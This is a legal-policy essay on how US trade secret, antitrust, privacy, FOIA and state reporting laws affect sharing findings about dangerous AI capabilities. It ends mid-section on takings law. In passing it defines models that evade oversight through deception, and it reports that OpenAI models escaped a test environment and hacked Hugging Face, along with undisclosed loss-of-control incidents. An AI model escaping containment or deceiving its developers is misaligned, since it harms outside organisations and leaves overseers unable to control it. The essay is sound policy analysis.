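# Legal obstacles to sharing information about dangerous AI capabilities: intellectual property, competition law and privacy

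## What information is at stake, who needs it and which laws bear on it

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, test them for dangerous abilities before release. A test may show that a model can help design a pathogen or break into the software that runs a power station. Others then have good reason to want the finding: agencies that could prepare defences, rival developers whose own models may be weeks away from the same ability, researchers who could check the result, and allied governments whose power stations run the same software. The developer may be willing to tell them, but for several of these recipients nobody has fully answered the legal question of whether it can do so without losing its trade secrets, breaching competition law or exposing somebody's personal data. US law matters most, because most of the leading developers are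 American.

An AI capability is usually called dual-use if it could seriously harm public safety or security and may also serve defence. The standard example is finding exploitable flaws in software, because attackers and the engineers who patch the software both want the same list of flaws.

The nearest thing to an official definition came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Strictly, it defined a kind of model. A "dual-use foundation model" was one trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and uses across many contexts. It also had to perform at a high level, or need only easy modification to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the national economy,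 or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of the danger:

- making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws across many possible targets;
- letting a model escape human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse requests, to keep users away from the unsafe abilities.

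President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes, so the definition is now useful only as a description. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created its nearest successor, the narrower category of "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models belong in it, using a classified process that measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the category.

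### The proposal for coordinated disclosure

In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, in which O'Brien and colleagues proposed a process for reporting findings of this kind. They interviewed 66 experts and took the basic design from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a product reports it privately and delays publication while the maker fixes it.

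The scheme has three roles. A finder discovers the capability and reports it to a coordinator. The finder is usually the developer, but may be an evaluator under contract, an independent researcher or a government tester. The coordinator, preferably an office inside the US government, checks how serious the report is and passes it to the defenders able to act on it. The lead defender would be the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for a cyber capability and the Department of Health and Human Services for a biological one. AI companies and other private firms, such as DNA synthesis companies, also count as defenders. O'Brien and colleagues expected between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, most of them at first from five to ten companies, and estimated that the office would cost about $8 million a year.

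Early warning gives those who can help time to prepare, but it is useful only while hostile actors either do not know that the capability exists or cannot obtain a model that has it. The information therefore has to reach everyone who can help and hardly anyone else. The maker of a flawed software product can patch it, but a capability found in one company's model will probably appear in its competitors' models before long. Competitors are therefore among those who most need the information, which makes the legal questions harder.

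O'Brien and colleagues also drew up a list of what a report should contain:

- the name and address of the developer, or of the evaluator if that is someone else;
- an identifier for the model;
- a marking for how sensitive the information is;
- a full account of the tests for dual-use capabilities, with results, scope and the parties involved;
- present and planned safeguards, including plans for responding to an incident;
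- the computing power used in training: how much, for how long, on what chips, where and from which provider.

They would leave out four things altogether: model architecture, training data, training techniques and fine-tuning techniques (further training that adapts a finished model). These are commercially sensitive, and a thief could use them to build a competing system. Defenders can mostly do without them, since someone protecting a water plant needs to know what the model can do and has little need to know how it was built. Leaving them out reduces the trade secret problem but does not remove it, because the list still includes the quantity of chips and the length of a training run, from which a competitor would learn a good deal.

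Many of the experts complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A company unsure which capabilities count may report too much, to avoid liability for not reporting, or too little, for fear that a report will fall outside whatever legal protection exists.

O'Brien and colleagues suggested some partial legal protections but left the main legal questions open. In one sentence of their research agenda, they call for legal research on intellectual property, antitrust and data privacy, because civilian and military agencies, competitors, academics and foreign governments may all need the information.

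### A sample report

In a hypothetical case, a developer is six weeks from releasing a model when it finds, in final testing, that the model can discover and exploit flaws in industrial control software, the programs that open valves and run pumps in factories and utilities. The developer writes a capability report, a document that states what dangerous ability a model showed, how the developer tested it and what safeguards exist.

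| Field | Contents of the sample report |
|---|---|
| Developer | Company name and address; name of an outside firm that ran some of the tests |
| Model | Internal identifier of the unreleased model; planned release date |
| Test results | How often the model found and exploited flaws in a simulated plant; which control products had the flaws |
| Safeguards | Training to refuse such requests; monitoring of accounts; a response plan |
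| Compute used | Amount of computation, number and type of chips, length of training, cloud provider |
| Example transcripts | Three sessions by the company's own testers; one by an engineer at a utility with early access, who pasted in a configuration file containing colleagues' names |

The transcripts are not on O'Brien and colleagues' list, but without them, a defender who had only a success rate could not easily tell whether the model had found new flaws or repeated old ones.

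Real tests have already come close to this case. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems, but cautioned that the failure did not prove the model weak at such attacks. By May, according to gentic.news, which cited the institute, a newer version of the model had completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. Success in a simulation does not prove that a model could attack a working plant, but a developer with that result would have something to report.

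### Trade secrets, competition and privacy

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) for the federal trade secrets chapter, almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Reasonable measures include limiting access to staff who need to know, nondisclosure agreements and secure networks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Trade Secrets Law in the United States* (2023). An owner can sue for misappropriation, which covers acquiring a secret by theft, bribery or other improper means, and disclosing or using it in breach of a duty of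 secrecy. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful.

Trade secret law does not stop the developer from sending out its own test results, but doing so can put their protection at risk. Sharing them with a recipient bound to confidentiality is ordinarily compatible with taking reasonable measures to keep them secret, but sharing them with someone free to publish may end the secret for good. A rival that learns only that the ability is achievable may try to develop it independently, and the developer would struggle to prove that the rival had misused anything. The utility's configuration file may be the utility's own trade secret. If the developer received it under a duty of confidence and passes it on without consent, the developer could be committing misappropriation.

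Antitrust law protects competition so that customers don't pay more or get less. Its main rule here is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Under the per se rule, courts treat certain kinds of agreement as illegal without considering any justification for them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lists price fixing, bid rigging and dividing up markets among these, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that courts typically treat agreements to restrict output the same way. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which the FTC describes as an inquiry into the nature of the agreement, the harm it could do and whether it is reasonably necessary to achieve some benefit to competition.

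If the developer only sends the sample report to a rival, the rule of reason most likely applies, and the developer would probably win. Felstead doubts that genuine safety collaboration of this sort breaks the law. The main weakness in the developer's position is that the report also reveals a planned release date and the existence of an unreleased product. Both are competitively sensitive information, which can help rivals coordinate even if they never make an agreement. If the two companies also agree that neither will release a model with this ability until the control software has patches, they are agreeing to restrict output. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would then apply the per se rule, in which case the companies may never get to argue that their motive was safety.

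Felstead considers deterrence the larger problem. The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases, so reassurance from one of them does not prevent another from suing. The evidence that this uncertainty holds companies back comes mostly from their own statements, such as Anthropic's 2024 request for guidance on safety coordination. These statements are still useful evidence, but they deserve a little less weight because companies would want more legal freedom anyway.

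Privacy law protects the people whom information is about. Personal data means information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which can include account details, an internet address or a conversation. The United States has no general privacy statute; separate federal and state laws cover particular kinds of records and businesses. The European Union and Britain apply general rules to nearly all personal data. All these laws limit who may collect, use or pass on the data, and for what purpose. In the sample report, the privacy problem is almost entirely in the transcripts, especially the engineer's session and the colleagues' names. Deleting names may not be enough. In his 2023 order, published in the Federal Register, President Biden warned that AI makes it easier to re-identify people and to link and infer facts about them.

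All three laws can apply to one document because they protect different people. The developer can waive its own secrecy, but not the privacy of an engineer's colleagues or the interest of customers in a competitive market. Precautions can also conflict. Trimming the transcripts protects the people in them but gives defenders less evidence. Sharing the report with only two or three trusted rivals keeps the secret safer but looks more like a private arrangement among competitors.

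### Voluntary sharing and compulsory reporting

Much depends on whether a developer reports voluntarily or because the law requires it. US policy has tried both. In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on subjects including dangerous capabilities, as quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The phrase "work toward" commits a company to very little, and the sentence specifies no recipient or deadline.

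Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act and instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of potential dual-use foundation models to report the results of their red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker. The list of subjects in the Federal Register included finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. The order would therefore have clearly covered the test results in the sample report if the model was above its threshold, initially 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training for most models. Even then, O'Brien and colleagues thought the legal basis was weak, because the government had previously used this authority under the Act only for limited surveys of the defence industry. The reporting duty ended when the order was revoked.

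The 2026 order again takes a voluntary approach. It calls for a framework under which developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The White House expressly said that this part of the order does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance. The framework provides for access to the model rather than a written report. The order also set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It could receive the particular flaws in the sample report, but it has no stated role in handling the broader finding that the model can go on producing more of them.

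The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by leading developers, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting a little differently in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and happens before anything goes wrong. Incident reporting follows an event that meets a set threshold, runs only from company to authority, and is usually a legal duty. The sample report fits neither description neatly because it is a formal document about a specific finding, but no incident has occurred. The Forum argues that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to reporting duties. Such duties would bind the companies that fund the Forum, but the argument is still plausible.

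A developer that volunteers a report can negotiate who sees it and what they may do with it, but if someone later sues, it cannot argue that the law required the disclosure. A developer compelled to report cannot refuse or choose the recipient, and the safety of its secrets depends on the law that compels it, but obeying that law is often a defence. Felstead notes, for instance, that companies that pause development because a law requires it do not violate antitrust law. Privacy statutes also commonly allow disclosures that another law demands. This protection covers only the disclosure the law requires, so a developer obliged to report to one agency gains no protection when it sends the same document to a rival or a foreign government.

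## Testing agreements with the US Commerce Department and the protection of trade secrets

A developer volunteering its report would probably go first to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests unreleased models under agreements with the companies that build them. CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

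The first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a memorandum of understanding that gives the institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements also provide for joint research on capabilities, risks and ways to reduce them. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies.

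Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses their requests. Evaluators from across government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

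In its announcements, NIST disclosed much less about the legal terms. It did not state the legal form of the 2026 agreements, and neither announcement covers confidentiality, ownership of results or which other agencies may keep a copy. Even the name "memorandum of understanding" does not show whether an agreement is binding, because officials use it for both binding contracts and statements of intent. An outsider can therefore work out only what protection the general law would give and where a private clause might improve on it.

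### The 30-day review

Executive Order 14409 opened a second route into government in June 2026, in which CAISI has only a small part. The White House assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design the framework. They must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST, among others. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that this puts the government's established model testers in a supporting role, and argues that CAISI should lead.

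Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. The final order cut this to 30. The model then goes to "trusted partners", organisations chosen for early access, so the general public may wait longer. Senator Warner has introduced a bill that would replace the voluntary arrangement with a compulsory NSA review backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

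The order requires only "appropriate" protection for the developer's secrets. The details would be in the framework, which the White House has not published. The companies at the White House briefing agreed to the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), so they presumably know more about its terms than outsiders do. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce against the United States, so a developer would need some other law to sue under if an official broke the promise of confidentiality.

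Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the framework in September 2026 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal agency records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It withheld one of them, the seven-page framework itself, partly under exemption 1, which covers only properly classified information. A court may want the government to explain this, because Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes a White House official who in August described the framework as unclassified.

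Another 28 records were messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners. For these, the government relied partly on exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, because it had taken the names from customer lists submitted in confidence. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of this. Still, the government is already using exemption 4 on behalf of AI companies, and a capability report would depend on that exemption most.

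### What exemption 4 protects

Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that is "obtained from a person" and is privileged or confidential. Most of the sample report would have to be withheld under the second category. Since 1983, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has limited "trade secret" under FOIA to things like secret formulas and processes used to make a product. A table of how often a model broke into a simulated plant would not meet that definition, although it might well meet the broader one used in lawsuits between companies.

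The Supreme Court changed the meaning of "confidential" in 2019. Courts had followed a 1974 decision of the D.C. Circuit, under which a company usually had to show that release would probably cause it substantial competitive harm. In 1992 the same court adopted an easier test for information given voluntarily, asking only whether the company would customarily keep it from the public. The 2019 case, Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media, began when the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop in the country took in food stamps. The majority rejected the competitive harm test because nothing in the statute's wording supported it.

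Under the new rule, information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required, so a developer should get one in writing before sending anything. Even a loosely worded memorandum would help, because the document need not be an enforceable contract to count as evidence of the assurance.

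Congress had meanwhile restored a version of the harm test. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The amendment did not apply to the Argus Leader's request, which was made earlier. In Seife v. FDA (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that the protected interests are the submitter's commercial or financial interests, so a developer will probably have to explain how disclosure would harm them.

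If a journalist requested the sample report from CAISI, the claims would vary in strength:

| Part of the report | Likely strength of an exemption 4 claim |
|---|---|
| Developer's name | Weak, if CAISI has already announced an agreement with the company |
| Model identifier and release date | Strong before release, poor afterwards |
| Test results | Good for the details; doubtful for overall success rates if the developer normally publishes them |
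| Safeguards | Good for how account monitoring works; weak for anything the company advertises |
| Compute used | Good, unless the company has disclosed it elsewhere |
| Example transcripts | Good for the testers' sessions; the configuration file is the utility's secret, and a separate privacy exemption may cover the colleagues' names |

The test results would probably cause the most argument. Developers often publish results of dangerous capability tests when they release a new model. A requester could argue that a company that does this does not "customarily" keep such results private. The company's best answer is that it publishes summaries and never names the vulnerable control products. That answer seems right for the names but rather weak for the summary figures. The agency must also release any part it can reasonably separate from the rest, so the journalist might receive a heavily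 redacted report.

Under a 1987 executive order, agencies generally have to warn a company before releasing information it has marked as confidential, and consider its objections. The agency warns whoever submitted the record, which in the sample case is the developer, so the utility whose configuration file is in the transcripts might never hear of the request.

### The Trade Secrets Act and sharing between agencies

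Exemption 4 only allows an agency to withhold information, but the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. An official who violates the Act faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses their job. The D.C. Circuit has held that the Act covers at least everything within exemption 4, so if the exemption applies, CAISI ordinarily may not choose to release the report.

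The Trade Secrets Act does more to deter disclosure than to help a company after one. Prosecutions are rare, and in Chrysler v. Brown (1979) the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue under the Act. A company can ask a court to stop a planned release as unlawful agency action, but this works only if it learns of the release in time. A separate federal statute lets companies sue rivals over trade secrets, but it excludes otherwise lawful government activity. The Trade Secrets Act also does not cover most outside contractors, so an expert whom CAISI hired to help with a test might owe the developer only what the expert's own contract required.

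Suppose CAISI wants to send the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would naturally lead the response to an attack on control systems. The Act prohibits making the information known "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". Read literally, that includes telling an official in another department. Agencies commonly read it less strictly and treat sharing for an official purpose as part of an official's job. That reading is sensible, since the government could hardly function otherwise, but the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

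*Chrysler* makes the executive order a doubtful source of authority. The Court held that a regulation can authorise disclosure only if it rests on power that Congress granted, and it rejected regulations that the Labor Department had based largely on an executive order. That case concerned release to the public, which is more serious than a transfer between agencies. Even so, Protect Democracy alleges that the government has named no statute as the basis for the review framework. According to Bot Mutiny, the government identified only one record as bearing on its legal authority, a draft executive order, which it also withheld.

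The Paperwork Reduction Act helps a little by letting agencies exchange information they obtained through a "collection of information", provided that no other law forbids it. A collection normally means putting identical questions to ten or more people, and CAISI has announced individual agreements with only five companies, so the Act may not cover information obtained under them. Even if it does, the exchange must still comply with the Trade Secrets Act. A neighbouring clause is more useful to a developer because, when one agency passes information to another, it applies the penalties for unlawful disclosure to the recipient's staff as well.

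Consent is a firmer legal basis for sharing test results. A developer that signs an agreement allowing evaluators from named agencies to see its results has little basis to object when they do. NIST has said that evaluators from across government may participate in tests, which suggests that the agreements contain some consent of this kind. But consent to participation in a test may not cover keeping the report and using it for another purpose a year later.

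### Findings that the government makes itself

CAISI runs its own tests, which may find something the developer missed. These results may not get the same protection as the developer's own, because exemption 4 covers only information obtained from a person, and a federal agency is not a "person" for this purpose. Courts have accepted, however, that an agency's document can qualify where releasing it would reveal what a company had supplied. A developer could argue that CAISI obtained the model from the company and that any measurement reveals the model's properties. A requester would reply that the government designed the test, ran it and recorded the result. Both arguments are reasonable, but the requester's is closer to the wording of the exemption.

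Congress dealt with a similar problem for joint research. Under section 3710a of title 15, a federal laboratory may sign a cooperative research and development agreement with a company. The laboratory can contribute staff, services and equipment, though no money, and the company contributes resources of its own to a specified project. The statute then protects two kinds of information differently:

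- Confidential information that the laboratory obtains from the company in the course of the work "shall not" go to outsiders. This has no expiry date.
- Information that the work itself produces may have protection, including from FOIA, for up to five years after its development. It must be information that would have counted as confidential had it come from the company.

The second provision would cover CAISI's own results, but protection is optional and can last for any period up to five years, so the company should have the period written into the agreement. Five years is a long time for an AI model, but industrial control equipment often runs for decades, and a list of its unpatched flaws could still be dangerous when the period ends.

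It is unclear whether any of this applies to CAISI's agreements. The statute defines a cooperative research agreement mainly by what the parties do, and the "collaborative research" that NIST announced in 2024 sounds close to that definition. A company could argue in court that its memorandum was a cooperative research agreement under another name, but saying so in the memorandum itself would be far safer. NIST is used to making such agreements, and required members of the AI safety consortium it launched in 2024 to sign them.

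Who owns the results of testing depends on the kind of result. Nobody owns the fact that a model can break into a pump controller. A report written by federal employees has no copyright in the United States. If the testers invent a patentable testing method, a cooperative research agreement must give the company the option of an exclusive licence in an agreed field, while the government keeps the right to use the invention. Without such an agreement, the government normally owns what its employees invent at work.

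The software flaws are harder to handle because they are in a product made by a third company, which is not a party to the agreement but would want to know about them. CAISI might not tell the maker at once. Under a policy that the White House published in 2017, the government weighs whether to disclose newly found flaws or keep them for intelligence and law enforcement use. The policy allows for restrictions in agreements with private partners, so a developer that wants the maker to be told should negotiate a duty to notify it, and should do so before testing starts.

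### Lawyers, plaintiffs and regulators

Sending the report to CAISI could also weaken legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. The test results are probably not privileged, because privilege covers requests for legal advice but not the underlying facts. But an engineer might attach a privileged document, such as the legal department's memo on whether the company could release the model.

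Giving that memo to CAISI would generally waive the privilege against everyone else too. Companies have often asked courts to recognise "selective waiver", which would let them show a document to the government and still withhold it from private opponents. Nearly every federal appeals court to consider the idea has rejected it; the exception is the Eighth Circuit, which accepted it in 1978. A confidentiality agreement usually doesn't prevent the waiver. In 2006 the Tenth Circuit let stand an order requiring the telecoms company Qwest to give private plaintiffs documents it had shown to the Justice Department and the securities regulator, even though Qwest had written confidentiality agreements with both.

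Two rules limit how much legal protection a company loses by sharing documents with a federal agency. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, a company that shows an agency one privileged document loses privilege over others only if it made the disclosure deliberately, the documents concern the same subject, and fairness requires considering them together. Lawyers' preparations for litigation have separate protection, which a company normally loses only by showing them to an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will get them. CAISI is a research partner, so that protection might survive, but it would be safer not to give CAISI the lawyers' papers.

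Privilege is irrelevant to the factual report. If someone used the released model to attack a waterworks and the town sued the developer, the town could demand the test results directly from the company in pre-trial discovery. A FOIA exemption would not block that demand. The court might order the parties to keep the results secret, but the town's lawyers would still read them. The dated report would also show that the company knew about the danger before releasing the model. This gives companies a reason not to report, though a company that ran the tests and told nobody could look worse.

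Regulators may be the greater worry for developers. No published term of the CAISI agreements prevents another part of government from using a report against the company that supplied it. The Commerce Department also includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. According to Protect Democracy, the bureau issued a directive to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that led to the worldwide suspension of two models within ninety minutes. It lifted the controls on 30 June. Whatever prompted the directive, developers' lawyers will have noticed that the bureau and CAISI are in the same department. Congress might also see the reports, because FOIA expressly gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress.

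### Written agreements and protected categories

O'Brien and colleagues suggest written information-sharing agreements and protected categories of information. The agreements are easier to arrange because an agency and a company can sign one immediately. A good agreement would provide the assurance of privacy that *Argus Leader* calls for and help show that the company took reasonable measures to keep its secrets. It could also name the agencies that may see the report, bind contractors, protect CAISI's own results for the full five years and bar regulators from using the information.

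The agreement's weakness is that it binds only those who sign it. A promise from CAISI cannot bind a court or a plaintiff, and it might not bind the Federal Trade Commission. It cannot prevent disclosure of a record under FOIA if no exemption applies, or preserve privilege in courts that reject selective waiver. If CAISI broke the agreement, the company would have to prove that it was a binding contract before it could claim damages, and the trade secret would already be lost.

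A protected category attaches rules to the information itself, so the rules still apply when one agency passes it to another. The mildest version is the executive branch's common system for "controlled unclassified information", which has existed since 2010 and includes confidential business information. The label determines how officials must store a document and with whom they may share it, and it would reduce the risk that the sample report ends up in a general mailbox at an agency CAISI hadn't considered. But the label gives no protection from FOIA beyond the existing exemptions, and it does nothing about lawsuits.

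The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 gives much stronger protection. If a company voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of critical infrastructure and asks for protection, that information is exempt from disclosure under FOIA. Officials who wrongly disclose it face criminal penalties, and the company does not waive any privilege or trade secret protection by submitting it. If the company submitted the information in good faith, nobody may use the submission directly in a civil case without the company's consent. The Act therefore at least partly resolves most of the difficulties with the CAISI route, including the waterworks suit. The town could not use the submission itself, but could still seek the same facts from the developer's own files.

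The developer in the sample case could seek protection under this law today by sending its report to Homeland Security instead of Commerce. The flaws in particular control products seem to qualify as infrastructure information. The more general finding, that an unreleased model can keep discovering such flaws, is less certain to qualify, and a report about pathogen design might not qualify at all. Congress could remove the doubt by creating a similar category for capability reports and letting CAISI receive them. It would then have to decide how much to protect the companies, because a rule that keeps a report out of civil cases also makes it harder for someone injured by the model to prove what the developer knew.

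## California's reporting law and disclosure that a company cannot refuse

California, home to most of the leading US developers, has required certain reports since January 2026 under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. A developer can insist on terms or walk away when negotiating with CAISI, but it cannot refuse to make these reports. Much of the sample report, however, falls outside the Act.

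Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

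- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". In the first, someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) and death or injury results. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and the third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This fourth kind must be reported even if it causes no harm, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

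| Document | Who owes it | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident report | Every frontier developer | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Warning of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | 24 hours after discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models | Large developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |
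| Transparency report on a new model | Every frontier developer; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments and the results | By the day of release | The public |

An incident report needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and a note of whether it involved internal use. This is far less than the sample report contains, and the law does not require transcripts or chip counts. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

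### Redactions and onward sharing

A developer may redact the documents it publishes to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The last ground would let it remove personal data. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The legislature gave developers no equivalent right to redact what they send to the emergency office, though a company writing a "summary" has a good deal of control over what to include.

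California's public records law exempts incident reports and internal-risk summaries, so a journalist could not use it to obtain them. The state may still pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety, but they don't need the developer's consent. Once a federal agency has the report, the federal Freedom of Information Act applies instead of the state exemption.

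The California Legislature set stricter rules for the internal-risk summaries. The emergency office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the clause on passing reports to other authorities does not mention them. That clause also does not mention rival developers or foreign governments, which might be among the recipients that most need a warning.

The Act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A CAISI agreement could therefore override the state duty if it is a binding contract and forbids the developer to reveal certain results. Because the terms of those agreements are secret, California may have trouble telling whether a developer is right to rely on this clause.

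### A dangerous ability with no incident

The developer in the sample case has found a dangerous ability but owes no incident report, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone. The quarterly summary probably doesn't apply either. It covers risks from the company's own use of the model, and the concern here is what outsiders might do with the model after release.

The transparency report is more promising. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, but it can wait until release day, six weeks after the finding, and redact the details. If it cancels the release, it never has to publish the report. Giving a customer early access could bring the deadline forward, because "deploying" a model includes making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If the utility's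 engineer was using the model for ordinary work, the developer may already have missed the deadline.

Even the finding may fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers expert-level help to a human with weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A model that could shut down a waterworks on its own could qualify if the damage would be great enough, while one that guided a human hacker through the same attack might not. Developers also write the frameworks under which they assess these risks, so a capability that a company's framework omits might never appear in its summaries. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a watchdog group's allegation that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control.

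In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That is unsurprising given the law's definitions. No death or injury was reported, and the only kind of incident that needs no harm requires both deception of the developer and a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

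OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, then asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover another incident like the Hugging Face hack. It is less clear whether it would cover a successful attack on a simulated plant, which has no outside victim.

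The state can also obtain information through investigative subpoenas. It served one on OpenAI in September and sued the company in November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation, now in a public complaint, that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of losing control of agents during testing, after disclosing only 27 publicly. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports a company spokesperson's reply that the suit singles OpenAI out for a problem every major lab has identified. SB 53's records exemption covers only reports made under the Act, so a company answering a subpoena needs some other protection for its secrets.

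*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and argues that California should make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. That seems right, but better incident reporting would still leave out the warning most useful to defenders, which comes before any incident.

### New York's version and the threat of federal preemption

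New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's model but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, as Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. The shorter deadline does not affect the sample report, because that report describes no incident.

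Congress has not overridden either law. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, probably including both statutes. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that nobody had formally introduced the draft. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump has also issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation. The order cannot repeal a state statute by itself.

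California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer may then follow the federal standards instead. The voluntary 30-day review would be a poor candidate for designation because it does not involve incident reports.

### When compelled disclosure takes property

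A company forced to give up a secret may have a constitutional claim. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and this rule also binds the states. The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data to sell its pesticides. The agency could use the data when considering competitors' applications and could publish some of it.

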